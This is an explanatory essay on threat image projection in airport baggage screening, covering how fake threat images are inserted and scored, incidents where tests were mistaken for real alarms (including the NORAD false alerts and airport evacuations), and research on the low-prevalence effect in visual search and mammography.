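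Software can merge the X-ray images simply by multiplying them point by point, because the fraction of X-rays that passes through two overlapping objects is the product of the fractions that pass through each. If a pile of clothes lets through 40% and a gun lets through 10%, the two together let through 4%. This calculation gets the overlap roughly right, but it does not check whether a gun could physically fit there.

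A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the X-ray image contained a fake one. If it did, the software records a hit and removes the fake from the image, and the screener must inspect the bag again. The second inspection is needed because a screener who stopped searching after finding a fake gun may have missed a real knife in the same bag.

If the screener does not press the button in time, the software records a miss and displays a message that they missed a projected image. Machines made by Rapiscan have two adjustable time limits, an initial and a secondary decision time. The limit affects the score, because a screener who would have found a projected gun after 12 seconds is counted as having missed it if the limit is 10 seconds.

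When a screener presses the button on a bag with no fake in it, the screener sees a message that there was no fake, which means the suspicious object belongs to the passenger. Colleagues then search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive to find out whether the object is dangerous. The system logs this as a non-TIP alarm. If the screener correctly clears a bag with no fake in it, no message appears. The ordinary decisions that make up nearly the whole job therefore bring no more feedback than they did before TIP.

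### Fake items and fake bags

A CTI allows much more control than an FTI. The designers choose the bag, the threat and its position in advance, and an expert can inspect the finished image and reject it if it looks wrong or is far too easy. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a checked-baggage library built this way. Police experts chose 64 bombs and combined each with eight bags, which X-ray experts had rated for difficulty. The library also included every bag without its bomb.

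Nobody sees the finished FTI image before the screener does. The same gun may be obvious in a half-empty handbag and almost invisible behind a laptop, so two screeners with the same score may have faced tests of quite different difficulty. The random position can also produce images that no real bag could produce. At one airport, screeners considered about a third of the FTI images unrealistic.

CTIs can also measure false alarms, which FTIs cannot do properly. If the software inserts a stored bag known to be harmless and the screener declares it suspect, that is certainly a false alarm. A non-TIP alarm is ambiguous because the passenger may really have packed a knife, and the log does not distinguish that correct alarm from a false one. The cabin log in Hofer and Schwaninger's study also left out bags that screeners correctly cleared, so the total number of harmless bags had to be estimated.

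Suppose a screener inspects 1,000 bags without fakes and presses the button on 50, ten of which contain a forbidden item. The non-TIP alarm rate is 5%, but the false alarm rate is 40 out of at most 990, or about 4%. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording what each search finds, so that analysts can count the ten as hits. They saw non-TIP alarm rates from 0% to 19% among 333 cabin screeners. Some were clearly much readier to press the button than others, and judging them by hit rate alone rewards that readiness.

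Despite these advantages, CTIs are of no use at an ordinary cabin checkpoint. The screener sits beside the belt and can see the passengers and their luggage, so an image of a suitcase makes little sense when the next bag is a rucksack. But checked-baggage operators often work away from the passengers, so an extra bag on the screen does not stand out.

### How many fakes, from how many images

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports generally project FTIs into 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The airport studied used 2.9%. It had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images. Each library covered about 250 objects, with four images of each from different angles. About 600 of the images showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. The airport said that it replaced at least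 10% of the images every year and that its libraries complied with European Union rules. These figures describe practice and should not be read as legal minimums.

| Setting | Rate of fakes | Library |
|---|---|---|
| CTX 5000 pilot plan, 1996 (Cormier and Fobes) | 1 in 75 bags | about 200 images for the whole trial |
| CTX 5500, United States, 1999 (DOT Office of Inspector General) | typically 1 in 100, but 1 in 8 on one machine | 1,600 images |
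| Cabin baggage, 2005 (Hofer and Schwaninger) | 1 in 50 | standard FTI library |
| Checked baggage, 2005 (Hofer and Schwaninger) | 1 in 30 | about 1,000 images, half without a bomb |
| Cabin baggage, 2025 study (Buser and colleagues) | about 1 in 34 | about 1,000 images for each machine type |

The rate of fakes and the size of the library depend on each other, because frequent fakes use up the images faster. At the airport in the 2025 study, 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million fakes in four years, or roughly 1,650 each. With two libraries of 1,000 images, an average screener would have seen few images more than once or twice. They would have seen each library's 250 objects about three times each, in different views and bags. Replacing only a tenth of the images a year is therefore more reasonable than it sounds, although a screener who stays for a decade will get to know the collection.

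### Scores, retraining and national programmes

A typical TIP score is the screener's hit rate over a set period. Buser and colleagues report that the European Union requires additional training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold, and that some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The United States has a similar rule based on monthly scores.

A month is a short period for judging a screener. The average of 1,650 fakes in four years is about 34 a month, or somewhat more for people who did not work there the whole time. If the threshold were 75%, a screener who truly caught 80% of fakes would fall below it by chance in about 23% of months with 34 fakes. With 100 fakes, or about three months' worth, the risk falls to roughly 9%. A monthly threshold will therefore send some competent people to retraining, which does little harm if the training is useful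 but more if their pay depends on the score.

In the United Kingdom, regulations provide for TIP in cabin screening, and a contractor, QinetiQ, does much of the work. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a QinetiQ company page, describes more than 20 years of supporting the programme. QinetiQ creates and manages the threat items and supplies software that analyses the scores and identifies screeners' training needs. When another company builds a library from the threat items, QinetiQ checks the images for the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport. This check would catch a badly made gun image, but not a well-made one that is later projected into an impossible position.

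The US programme had trouble collecting its results even after federal officers replaced the airlines' contractors. *Aviation Security*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), charts the share of airports that did not report TIP data in fiscal years 2009 to 2014. Analysing large amounts of TIP data by hand is also complicated, error-prone and time-consuming, according to *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre that developed its own analysis tool.

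### Three-dimensional images and software that looks first

An early US patent, *Threat image projection system*, claimed that the method would need only minor modification for CT. This is about right for CTIs, since the CTX 5000 was already displaying stored CT bags in the 1990s. Merging a threat into a passenger's own bag is much harder. Two objects can overlap in a flat X-ray image because one may lie behind the other, but each point in a CT image has a single density, so a gun and a laptop cannot occupy the same point. The software has to find an empty space of the right size and a position in which the gun could plausibly rest.

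Dense metal also leaves streaks across a CT image, so a fake gun without them looks wrong. Screeners can rotate the image, which gives them more chances to notice a flaw. However, one stored 3D object provides every viewpoint, whereas a 2D library needs a separate image for each. Airports that move cabin screeners to a separate room could avoid the merging problem by using CTIs, because the screeners would no longer see the bags on the belt.

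The CTX 5000's software examined bags first, and operators saw only those with alarms, so InVision had to give each fake bomb a fake alarm as well. The operator's score therefore didn't measure how well the software detected bombs. An operator could catch every fake while the software missed real bombs that the operator never got to see.

It also changes the apparent prevalence of threats. At one fake in 75 bags, with 80% of the fakes showing bombs, about 1% of all bags appear to contain a bomb. But if the software raises an alarm on one passenger's bag in five, the operator sees 15 ordinary alarms for every fake, and about 5% of the bags that raise alarms appear to contain a bomb. If better software cuts the ordinary alarms to three for every fake, the figure rises to 20%. To keep the apparent prevalence steady, an airport has to set the rate of fakes per alarm rather than per bag, and adjust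 it whenever the software changes.

Other systems mark suspicious areas but still show every bag to a person. Their designers must decide whether to mark the fakes too. If every fake is marked, screeners never practise finding threats that the software misses, and they may learn to look only at the marked areas. They may learn to ignore the marks if no fakes have them. The most realistic mixture would leave fakes unmarked about as often as the software fails to mark real threats.

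## When tests are taken for real and real events for tests, 1979 to the 2020s

An injected event has to seem real until the operator responds. After that, everyone involved has to learn that it was fake, through a label such as a message on the screen, a distinctive data format or a phone call from whoever is running the test. When the label fails or arrives late, people can treat a test as an emergency. They can also dismiss an emergency as a test, especially if nearly every threat they have seen was fake.

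Missile warning officers and airport screeners have both mistaken tests for real events. The missile warning officers were shown fake attacks by accident, because test data and test messages ran on the same equipment as real warnings.

### False missile attacks in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass missile attack on the United States. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), data from a test scenario had entered the computers that handled live warnings. Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter.

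Officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was fake, and Brown thought they were right to start the alert procedures. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. But the warning satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles, also sent data directly to other command posts. Officials at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, noticed discrepancies within a minute. Within six minutes of the first alarm, officers had concluded that there was no attack. Air defence aircraft and the national emergency airborne command post took off during the incident, but the nuclear forces stayed at their normal level of alert.

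The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Brown counted from the first alarm, so the two accounts may simply use different starting points.

The official inquiry did not establish that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. That popular account may still be true, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats it. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

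The false alerts of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the communication lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning and differed only in having zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the incident for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. NORAD also had no display of what its own equipment was sending, so its staff could not see the false warnings. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

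All the command posts decided within minutes that the warnings were false. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the launch procedure was already under way.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the labelling failure, with the lines to SAC still connected. The fault reappeared, SAC's display again showed an attack, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

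### Fake weapons that closed airports

At 1:15 p.m. on 19 April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson airport saw an image of a bomb on her screen and pressed the button. It was a TIP image, but the message that should have identified it as a test did not appear. She called her supervisor, and they rechecked the bags on the belt but found nothing that matched. Officials then closed the security checkpoints and stopped departing flights.

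The search could not prove that the bomb was fake, because an image without a matching bag might mean either that there had never been a bomb or that someone had already carried it into the terminal. While staff were still investigating, a TSA spokeswoman said that they had detected a possible homemade bomb.

Associated Press' *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006) reports that the checkpoints reopened at 3:40 p.m., with officials still unsure whether there had been a threat. The magazine Baseline puts the reopening at about 4 p.m. and says that staff had by then traced the problem to the TIP software. The AP account fits better with what TSA's head, Kip Hawley, told reporters the next day, which was that staff had identified the image during an overnight audit of the library (news reports collected in Strazzere's *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More*, 2006). The airport was closed for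 about two and a half hours, but it took until the next day to confirm that the bomb was fake. The closure affected at least 120 flights, and Delta Air Lines put its loss at more than $1.3 million.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, argued that the staff had followed their procedures and blamed a design that let one X-ray machine shut a whole airport. He suggested screening passengers at each gate, so that a failure would affect only that gate. This would cost more in equipment and staff, but he guessed it would be cheaper overall once the cost of clearing airports was included.

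A smaller change, giving supervisors a list of recent projections, might also have helped, because a supervisor could have checked whether the bomb was one of them. The list would have to be independent of the part of the software that displays the message, or the same fault could disable both.

In April 2002, before the Atlanta evacuation, a screener in Los Angeles mistook a TIP image of a gun for a real one, and officials partly evacuated two terminals and delayed 15 flights. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* cites no software fault and reports that the authorities attributed the incident to the screener's mistake. Labeling an image as a test is of little use if the screener does not notice or understand the label.

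Within a few days in November 2004, images of weapons on X-ray screens led to the evacuation of terminals at Dulles, Miami and Chicago Midway. SecurityInfoWatch's *Airport Terminal Evacuated in Virginia* (2004) reports that screeners at Dulles could not tell whether they were looking at a test image or a real gun. TSA first blamed the TIP software, but its investigation found that the pictures were X-ray images of real weapons that screeners had found earlier and saved for training. Staff had left them open on the machines when a shift ended, and the next screeners saw the weapons as if they were in passengers' bags.

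The Midway case shows how a safeguard can mislead people when a test image comes from outside TIP. A TIP image would have vanished when the screener pressed the button, but this image of a hand grenade stayed on the screen, so the screener had good reason to believe it was real. By the time staff wanted to search the bag, its owner had left the checkpoint with it. Officials cleared about 500 passengers out of the terminal, and TSA took a week to correct its first explanation, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Screener Errors Triggered False Alarms, Evacuating Chicago's Midway Airport* (2004).

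Chicago's aviation department complained that nobody had warned other airports after the earlier false alarms. Its spokeswoman said in SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004) that the city would probably have handled the incident differently if it had known. TSA defended the evacuation because it had a duty to investigate any possible weapon beyond the checkpoint.

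The Atlanta and Los Angeles images were injected into live monitoring, whereas the three images in 2004 were training material that appeared on a live screen by mistake, much as the test scenario had at NORAD.

Covert tests carry a similar risk, but no software can reveal them. In a list of security breaches, The Seattle Times describes a search at an Alabama airport in March 2003 for four people who were never found. Officials reopened the airport at about 7:30 p.m., and the incident turned out to be a TSA test. The airport's managers said they had not known about it. Screeners must not know about a covert test, but there is less reason to keep it from everyone with the power to close the airport, since one informed person in the control room could have ended the search.

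### Real threats taken for tests

The opposite error, dismissing a real weapon as a test, is harder to count because the screener may never find out. Needless evacuations close terminals and get into the newspapers, but their number doesn't indicate how often people dismiss real threats.

Screeners do mistake real weapons for test images. TSA tells of a New Orleans officer, Derrick Williams, who had already found several guns at work when he saw a semi-automatic rifle on his screen. "I thought it was a TIP," he said. When he discovered it was real, he called a supervisor, who confirmed the find and located the passenger.

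His mistake did no harm because the first step is the same for a real gun and a fake one. A screener who is sure a gun is fake still has to press the button to get credit for it, and then learns whether it is real. The belief becomes dangerous when it changes what a person does, for example if a supervisor decides an image without a message is probably another software fault.

Missile warning officers often had experiences that could encourage this belief. In 1979 they held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and another 1,544 for routine matters. The State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained that false alerts were handled complacently. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers for recognising the false data of June 1980, but wondered whether they could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. An officer who has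 just traced an apparent attack to a faulty machine has reason to suspect the machine when another appears.

A less obvious version of the problem arises every day in X-ray bag screening. Adrian Schwaninger pointed out in 2009 that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake.

The message that there is no fake should often make a screener more worried, because the suspicious object must then belong to the passenger. Suppose that 100,000 bags contain 350 fake guns, one real gun and nine toys that look just like guns on an X-ray. A screener who sees what looks like a gun has a 1 in 360 chance of looking at the real one. The message rules out the 350 fakes, which raises the chance to 1 in 10.

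In daily work, however, screeners can come to assume that a bag is safe when they see the "no fake" message. Buser and colleagues note that many alarms without a fake are for bags that break minor rules, because a passenger has packed too much liquid or left a laptop inside. A screener may see the message hundreds of times and each time watch a colleague pull out a bottle of water. The assumption will then be right almost every time, which makes it hard to unlearn.

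Buser and colleagues give this as a reason to keep covert tests even where TIP scores measure performance well. In a covert test, the system correctly reports that there is no fake, yet the bag contains a weapon, which shows screeners that "no fake" does not mean "safe". At the airport in their study, the quality control team also discussed the result with the screeners afterwards.

Covert tests may come too rarely to make much difference. Their analysis covered about 2.5 covert tests for each screener tested over four years, compared with an average of roughly 1,650 fakes per screener. The true number of covert tests was higher, since they left out those with items hidden on the body, but it was still far below the number of fakes. They did not measure whether screeners make the assumption or whether covert tests correct it, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

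### Safeguards and their limits

Airports usually guard against this confusion by telling screeners within seconds that an item was fake. Even a very reliable message will sometimes fail if there are enough fakes. Suppose a country's screeners inspect a million bags a day and one bag in a hundred gets a fake. If the message fails for one fake in a million, an unlabelled fake will appear about every 100 days.

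Real bombs come through checkpoints much less often than that, so an unlabelled bomb on the screen is more likely to be a software fault, and a supervisor who dismissed it would probably be right. The same reasoning would be just as persuasive when the bomb was real, which is a good argument for a fixed rule.

TIP normally displays a message whether or not there is a fake, so a missing message suggests a fault. Staff would still have to treat the bag as dangerous, but they would also know to check the software straight away.

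Automatic removal of the fake adds a second signal, since the screener can see the gun disappear. As the Midway grenade showed, it applies only to images that the software knows it has inserted. Removal also comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the alarm. NORAD's computers had automatically passed the 1979 warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and clearing one display would not have informed the others. (A planted error in AI output poses the same difficulty once someone has copied the text elsewhere.)

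NORAD's main remedy was to separate tests from live work. It built a $16 million test centre away from its headquarters so that engineers no longer had to try out software on the live warning system. Brown also told the President that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system again without warning everyone concerned. NORAD gave the line-check messages their own format, with no space for a number of missiles, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

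These measures suit engineers who are testing equipment, but not an employer who wants to keep people alert, because the fakes must appear on the live screen without warning. The employer can still keep a second source of evidence free of fakes. In 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars provided that evidence. An exercise that also put false data into those sensors would have been more realistic but far more dangerous.

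At a checkpoint, the second source is the bag. A hand search can show whether an image was fake, but only if no bag has left. If the belt stops at the alarm and passengers can't reach the bags, a search that finds nothing strongly suggests that the software inserted the image. At Midway the passenger had already left, and in Atlanta officials could not rule out that a bag had left the checkpoint. Holding the bags would be much cheaper than moving the X-ray machines to every gate.

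The rule to treat everything as real until told otherwise protects against the worse error, which is taking a real event for a test. But when a test's label fails, people respond to the test as if it were real, and that creates pressure to relax the rule. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. This made a false alert less likely, but it used up some of the few minutes the bombers would have had to escape a real attack.

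The rule is easier to follow if the first steps cause little disruption and can be reversed. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines by arguing that the crews could shut them down again and that an attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. Similarly, an airport can stop one belt and hold its bags before closing every checkpoint, provided nobody has left with a suspect bag.

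Finally, an employer can suspend tests in a crisis so that staff know anything on the screen is real. The false gun in Los Angeles appeared a few hours before President Bush landed at the airport. Officials knew about the visit in advance, so they could have switched TIP off for the day. But most emergencies come without warning, and the first sign of one may be the image that staff have to interpret. Suspending tests would then come too late to help them interpret it.

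Suspending the fakes also makes targets rarer, which could make screeners more reluctant to report a threat when a miss would matter most. Staff would have to be sure that the suspension had taken effect on every machine, or a fake could appear after everyone had been told to expect none.

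## Rare targets and bursts of frequent ones, 2005 to the 2020s

Signals in the early vigilance experiments were usually brief, so an observer whose attention lapsed at the wrong moment missed them for good. An X-ray image of a bag, by contrast, normally stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that observers often miss rare targets even when the image stays visible in this way.

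In their experiment, people looked for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed up to 30%, according to the figures that Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) cite. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

The effect gave researchers a new reason to inject fake targets. Earlier researchers had mostly wanted fakes to keep people's detection from getting worse during a watch. But if rarity itself causes misses, even a rested screener is prone to them from the first bag of the shift. Radiologists also search for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women.

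### Looking and not looking

A screener can miss a gun by looking at it and deciding it is harmless, or by giving up before looking at it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a model by Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert that includes both kinds of miss. The observer examines one object after another and compares the evidence for each with a criterion. If no object meets the criterion, the observer eventually reaches a quitting threshold and reports that there is no target. As targets become rarer, the criterion gets stricter and the observer quits sooner.

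There is evidence for both parts of the model. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. As for the criterion, when Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags, people shifted the other way and raised more false alarms. Their "yes" answers did not get faster, though, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. This counts against the idea that people rush whichever answer they give most often.

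Habit explains some misses in easy searches. After hundreds of "no" answers, people sometimes press "no" even though they have seen the target. Participants caught these mistakes when Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let them correct their last answer. Chen and Howe report that in harder searches, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

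Becker and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest people miss rare targets when deciding rather than when searching. In 2022 Taylor and others asked people to pick the object that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. The rarity of targets then made no difference, and when a target was present, people often picked it. This method wouldn't work at an airport, because it flags an object in every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step in which people said whether the object they had picked was a target. The low-prevalence effect came back, which suggests that people can pick out a rare target and still decide that it isn't one.

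### Ten bursts in a thousand bags

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven methods that Wolfe's group tried in 2007 to reduce the effect, including having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly and adding other, more common targets. Only one increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

The successful method interrupted searches for rare targets with short bursts of frequent ones. People first searched 300 training X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then judged 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this series. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and people got feedback after each answer. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent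 ones.

The bursts contained 200 targets, compared with 20 in the ordinary images, and added 40% to the work. Airports generally project fake threats into only 1% to 4% of bags.

Feedback also revealed when a burst was under way. An ideal observer would loosen the criterion during the burst, tighten it as soon as the feedback stopped, and miss as many rare targets as before. Bursts therefore work only if people are slow to readjust. Chen and Howe say that the effect of a period of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to repeat the bursts often. People who worked with bursts every day might also learn that no feedback means no targets, and readjust faster. None of the experiments described here followed people long enough to show whether this happens.

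Becker and colleagues repeated the burst experiment with a simpler task and compared bursts with scattered fakes, which are closer to what airports use. Their 102 students looked for a T among 12 shapes, most of them Ls with a slightly displaced stem. Each student judged 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T, once with injected images and once without. About half the students saw the injected images in a single burst of 50 in the middle, half of which contained a T. The others saw 50 injected images scattered at random, all with a T. Both groups received feedback only on the injected images.

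Students found more of the rare Ts with either method, and the gains did not differ significantly. They also searched longer before saying that no T was there, on average 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Scattered fakes have the advantage of letting an employer track someone's score through the shift without taking them off the job. But the rate of fakes was again far above airport levels, raising the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%.

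### Newly trained screeners and cytologists

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 American screeners as part of their final evaluation after training, so the screeners had more at stake than students looking for letters. They searched simulated bags in five blocks. In each of the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. The fourth block was the burst, with threats in half of the bags and full feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again and there was no feedback.

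The screeners detected threats better during the burst than before it. In the fifth block, after the burst, they still did better than in the first three and were more willing to report a threat. The experiment ended with that block, so it does not show whether the benefit would have lasted until the end of a shift. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the experiment compared earlier and later work by the same people.

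In 2011, Karla Evans and others used bursts of frequent targets with cytologists, who look for signs of cervical cancer in cell samples. The cytologists became more willing to report an abnormality during the burst, and remained somewhat more willing for the samples that followed. Chen and Howe report a similar result.

### Test cancers in a hospital's ordinary work

Nobody had yet shown that rarity affects experts who believe they are dealing with real patients. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this by planting cases in the work of a hospital's breast screening service (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013).

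The researchers took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them invented names and records, and slipped them into the normal workload over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read them, with one radiologist per mammogram. The radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported spotting one earlier. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which the researchers considered too small an increase to change anyone's behaviour. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

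| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in ordinary work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

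Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have made the gap smaller. This is plausible, but people may also take unusual care when they know that researchers will score every answer. Reading 100 cases in one sitting also differs from a normal day's work, and the researchers admit that a clean comparison is impossible. Staff at a screening clinic would notice if half of the patients had cancer.

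Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to check radiologists' work. To improve detection, hospitals would have to inject targets much more often, and the radiologists would notice.

Operators are unlikely to overcome the effect of rare targets through determination alone. One of the researchers wrote in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, published by Scientific American, that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity.

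### Feedback, true and false

Bursts combine frequent targets with feedback, and researchers have tried to separate the two. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), Jeremy Schwark and colleagues gave false feedback without changing how often targets appeared. They started from the idea that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms.

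This rule leads to many misses when targets are rare. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity of d′ = 2 checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a target. Under this rule, the observer makes about seven misses and seven false alarms, which means missing about 70% of the targets while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the harmless bags. An observer trying to make as few errors as possible would be even stricter about reporting a target and would miss about nine of the ten.

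If people balance their errors in this way, convincing them that they have missed more targets should make them report targets more often. Schwark and colleagues falsely told some participants that they had missed targets. These participants found more targets and raised more false alarms.

An employer would be unwise to copy this, because a false message about a miss accuses a screener of a mistake they did not make, and a screener who discovered the trick would have reason to doubt the true messages too. The experiment is more useful for explaining why screeners gradually report less. A bag search often reveals a false alarm, but a missed knife usually goes unnoticed, so a screener who balances the errors they know about will report fewer targets over time. A message about a missed fake partly corrects this imbalance.

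In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reports that people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare, which is the usual low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, people did not miss more targets when they were rare, but they raised more false alarms. The effect may therefore depend on what people learn about their errors as well as on how often targets appear. Feedback on fakes should help if it mainly reveals misses, but it could make people more reluctant to report targets if it mainly reveals false alarms.

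Becker and colleagues tested true feedback with 81 students. Everyone did one block with injected targets and one without, but only some got feedback on the injected ones. Students looked for two kinds of target, and 80% of the injected targets were of one kind. For that kind, the hit rate in ordinary images rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and it also rose without feedback. This contradicts Wilkinson's 1964 finding that extra tones did not help without feedback.

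Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because students who got it had a hit rate of 75%, against 68% for the others. This is weak support, because the difference between the groups did not depend significantly on whether the block contained injected targets, and blocks without them contained no feedback. The students who got feedback may simply have been better searchers. A better reason for feedback is that people miss about 30% of the injected targets when nobody points them out, and a missed target can't make targets seem more common.

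### What common fakes do to other threats

Screeners may learn to look for the particular items used as fakes. If a library contains many handguns and no ceramic knives, they could become very good at finding handguns but miss a ceramic knife. The 2007 experiments were an early sign of this risk. Having to report a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. But when the task was to find any tool, a common tool did help people find a rare one.

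Becker and colleagues examined this with 160 students who looked for either a T or an O among harmless Ls, which resemble the T, and Qs, which resemble the O. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary images, and the experimenters varied which of the two they injected. The more often they injected a target, the more its detection improved. When all the injected targets were Ts, for example, detection of Ts improved most, while detection of Os fell slightly, by an amount that chance could easily explain.

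Eye tracking showed how injected targets could cause harm, though the absence of clear harm is somewhat reassuring. In a follow-up with 32 students and 24 shapes in each image, injected targets raised the overall hit rate from 68% to 76%. Students inspected about 17 shapes before saying that no target was there, with or without injection, but injection changed the order in which they inspected them. If most injected targets were Os, students looked at the Qs first, and this preference lasted for roughly the first 12 fixations. Misses in which the student never looked at the target fell from 17.8% of targets to 12.5%, while those in which the student looked at the target and rejected it did not change significantly.

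In this experiment, injection mostly changed where people looked, which helps with targets that resemble the fakes. But people who look at one kind of object first may not get to other kinds before they run out of time. This is a greater risk for screeners, who have a queue, than for the students, who could take as long as they liked.

These results also count against another explanation of the low-prevalence effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes the effect to lapses of attention. The experimenters interrupted people after a quarter of the searches and asked whether they had been thinking about the task. If injected targets worked mainly by keeping people attentive, they should help people find every kind of target, including a kind that is never injected, but in the experiment with Ts and Os they did not.

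Real threats vary much more than two letters do. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in baggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but for the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they spotted only 27% of the items. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, which would exaggerate the gap. But Mitroff and Biggs report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that the data cover millions of searches. They also point out that medicine has the same problem. Cancer may appear in 0.5% of mammograms, but one of its signs, a distortion of the breast's normal structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

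In 2010, Hayward Godwin and colleagues had people search X-ray images for two kinds of threat, one much more common than the other. People performed worse when searching for both kinds at once than when searching for one. They did even worse on the rarer kind because it was rare, so the common threat did not keep them alert to it.

How much this matters for a fixed library depends on what counts as a "kind" of threat. The airport library described earlier held about 250 objects, and the software projected one into 2.9% of bags. If every object came up equally often, a screener would see each one about once in 8,600 bags, less often than the rarest items in the game. But about 600 of the 1,000 images showed bombs, so a fake bomb appeared in about 1.7% of bags. That may be often enough to help if screeners respond to bombs as a category, but probably not if they respond to particular shapes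 and colours.

The evidence is mixed on whether fakes help people find threats that differ from them. Seeing some tools helped people find other tools, and the bursts of 2007 worked with guns and knives that were different from those in the ordinary images but looked similar. Becker and colleagues think that a varied set of weapons might help people find weapons in general, but have not tested this. In any case, a library should include fakes of every kind of threat that matters, and an airport should not expect them to help with a weapon that resembles nothing in the library.

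Rewards could help operators detect rare kinds of target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. Prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted, so a bonus for finding rare threats would reduce the bias toward common ones but not remove it.

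### Better detection or more false alarms

Chen and Howe investigated whether injection improves sensitivity in breast screening or only makes people readier to say "yes", and hoped the answer would justify a clinical trial.

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed having one first reader instead of two and using the time saved for catch trials. They tested this on students with simulated images, 4% of which contained a target. Every catch trial contained a target and was followed by feedback. Adding about 71 catch trials for every 100 ordinary images raised the share with a target to 44%. They told the students why the catch trials were there, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists about them.

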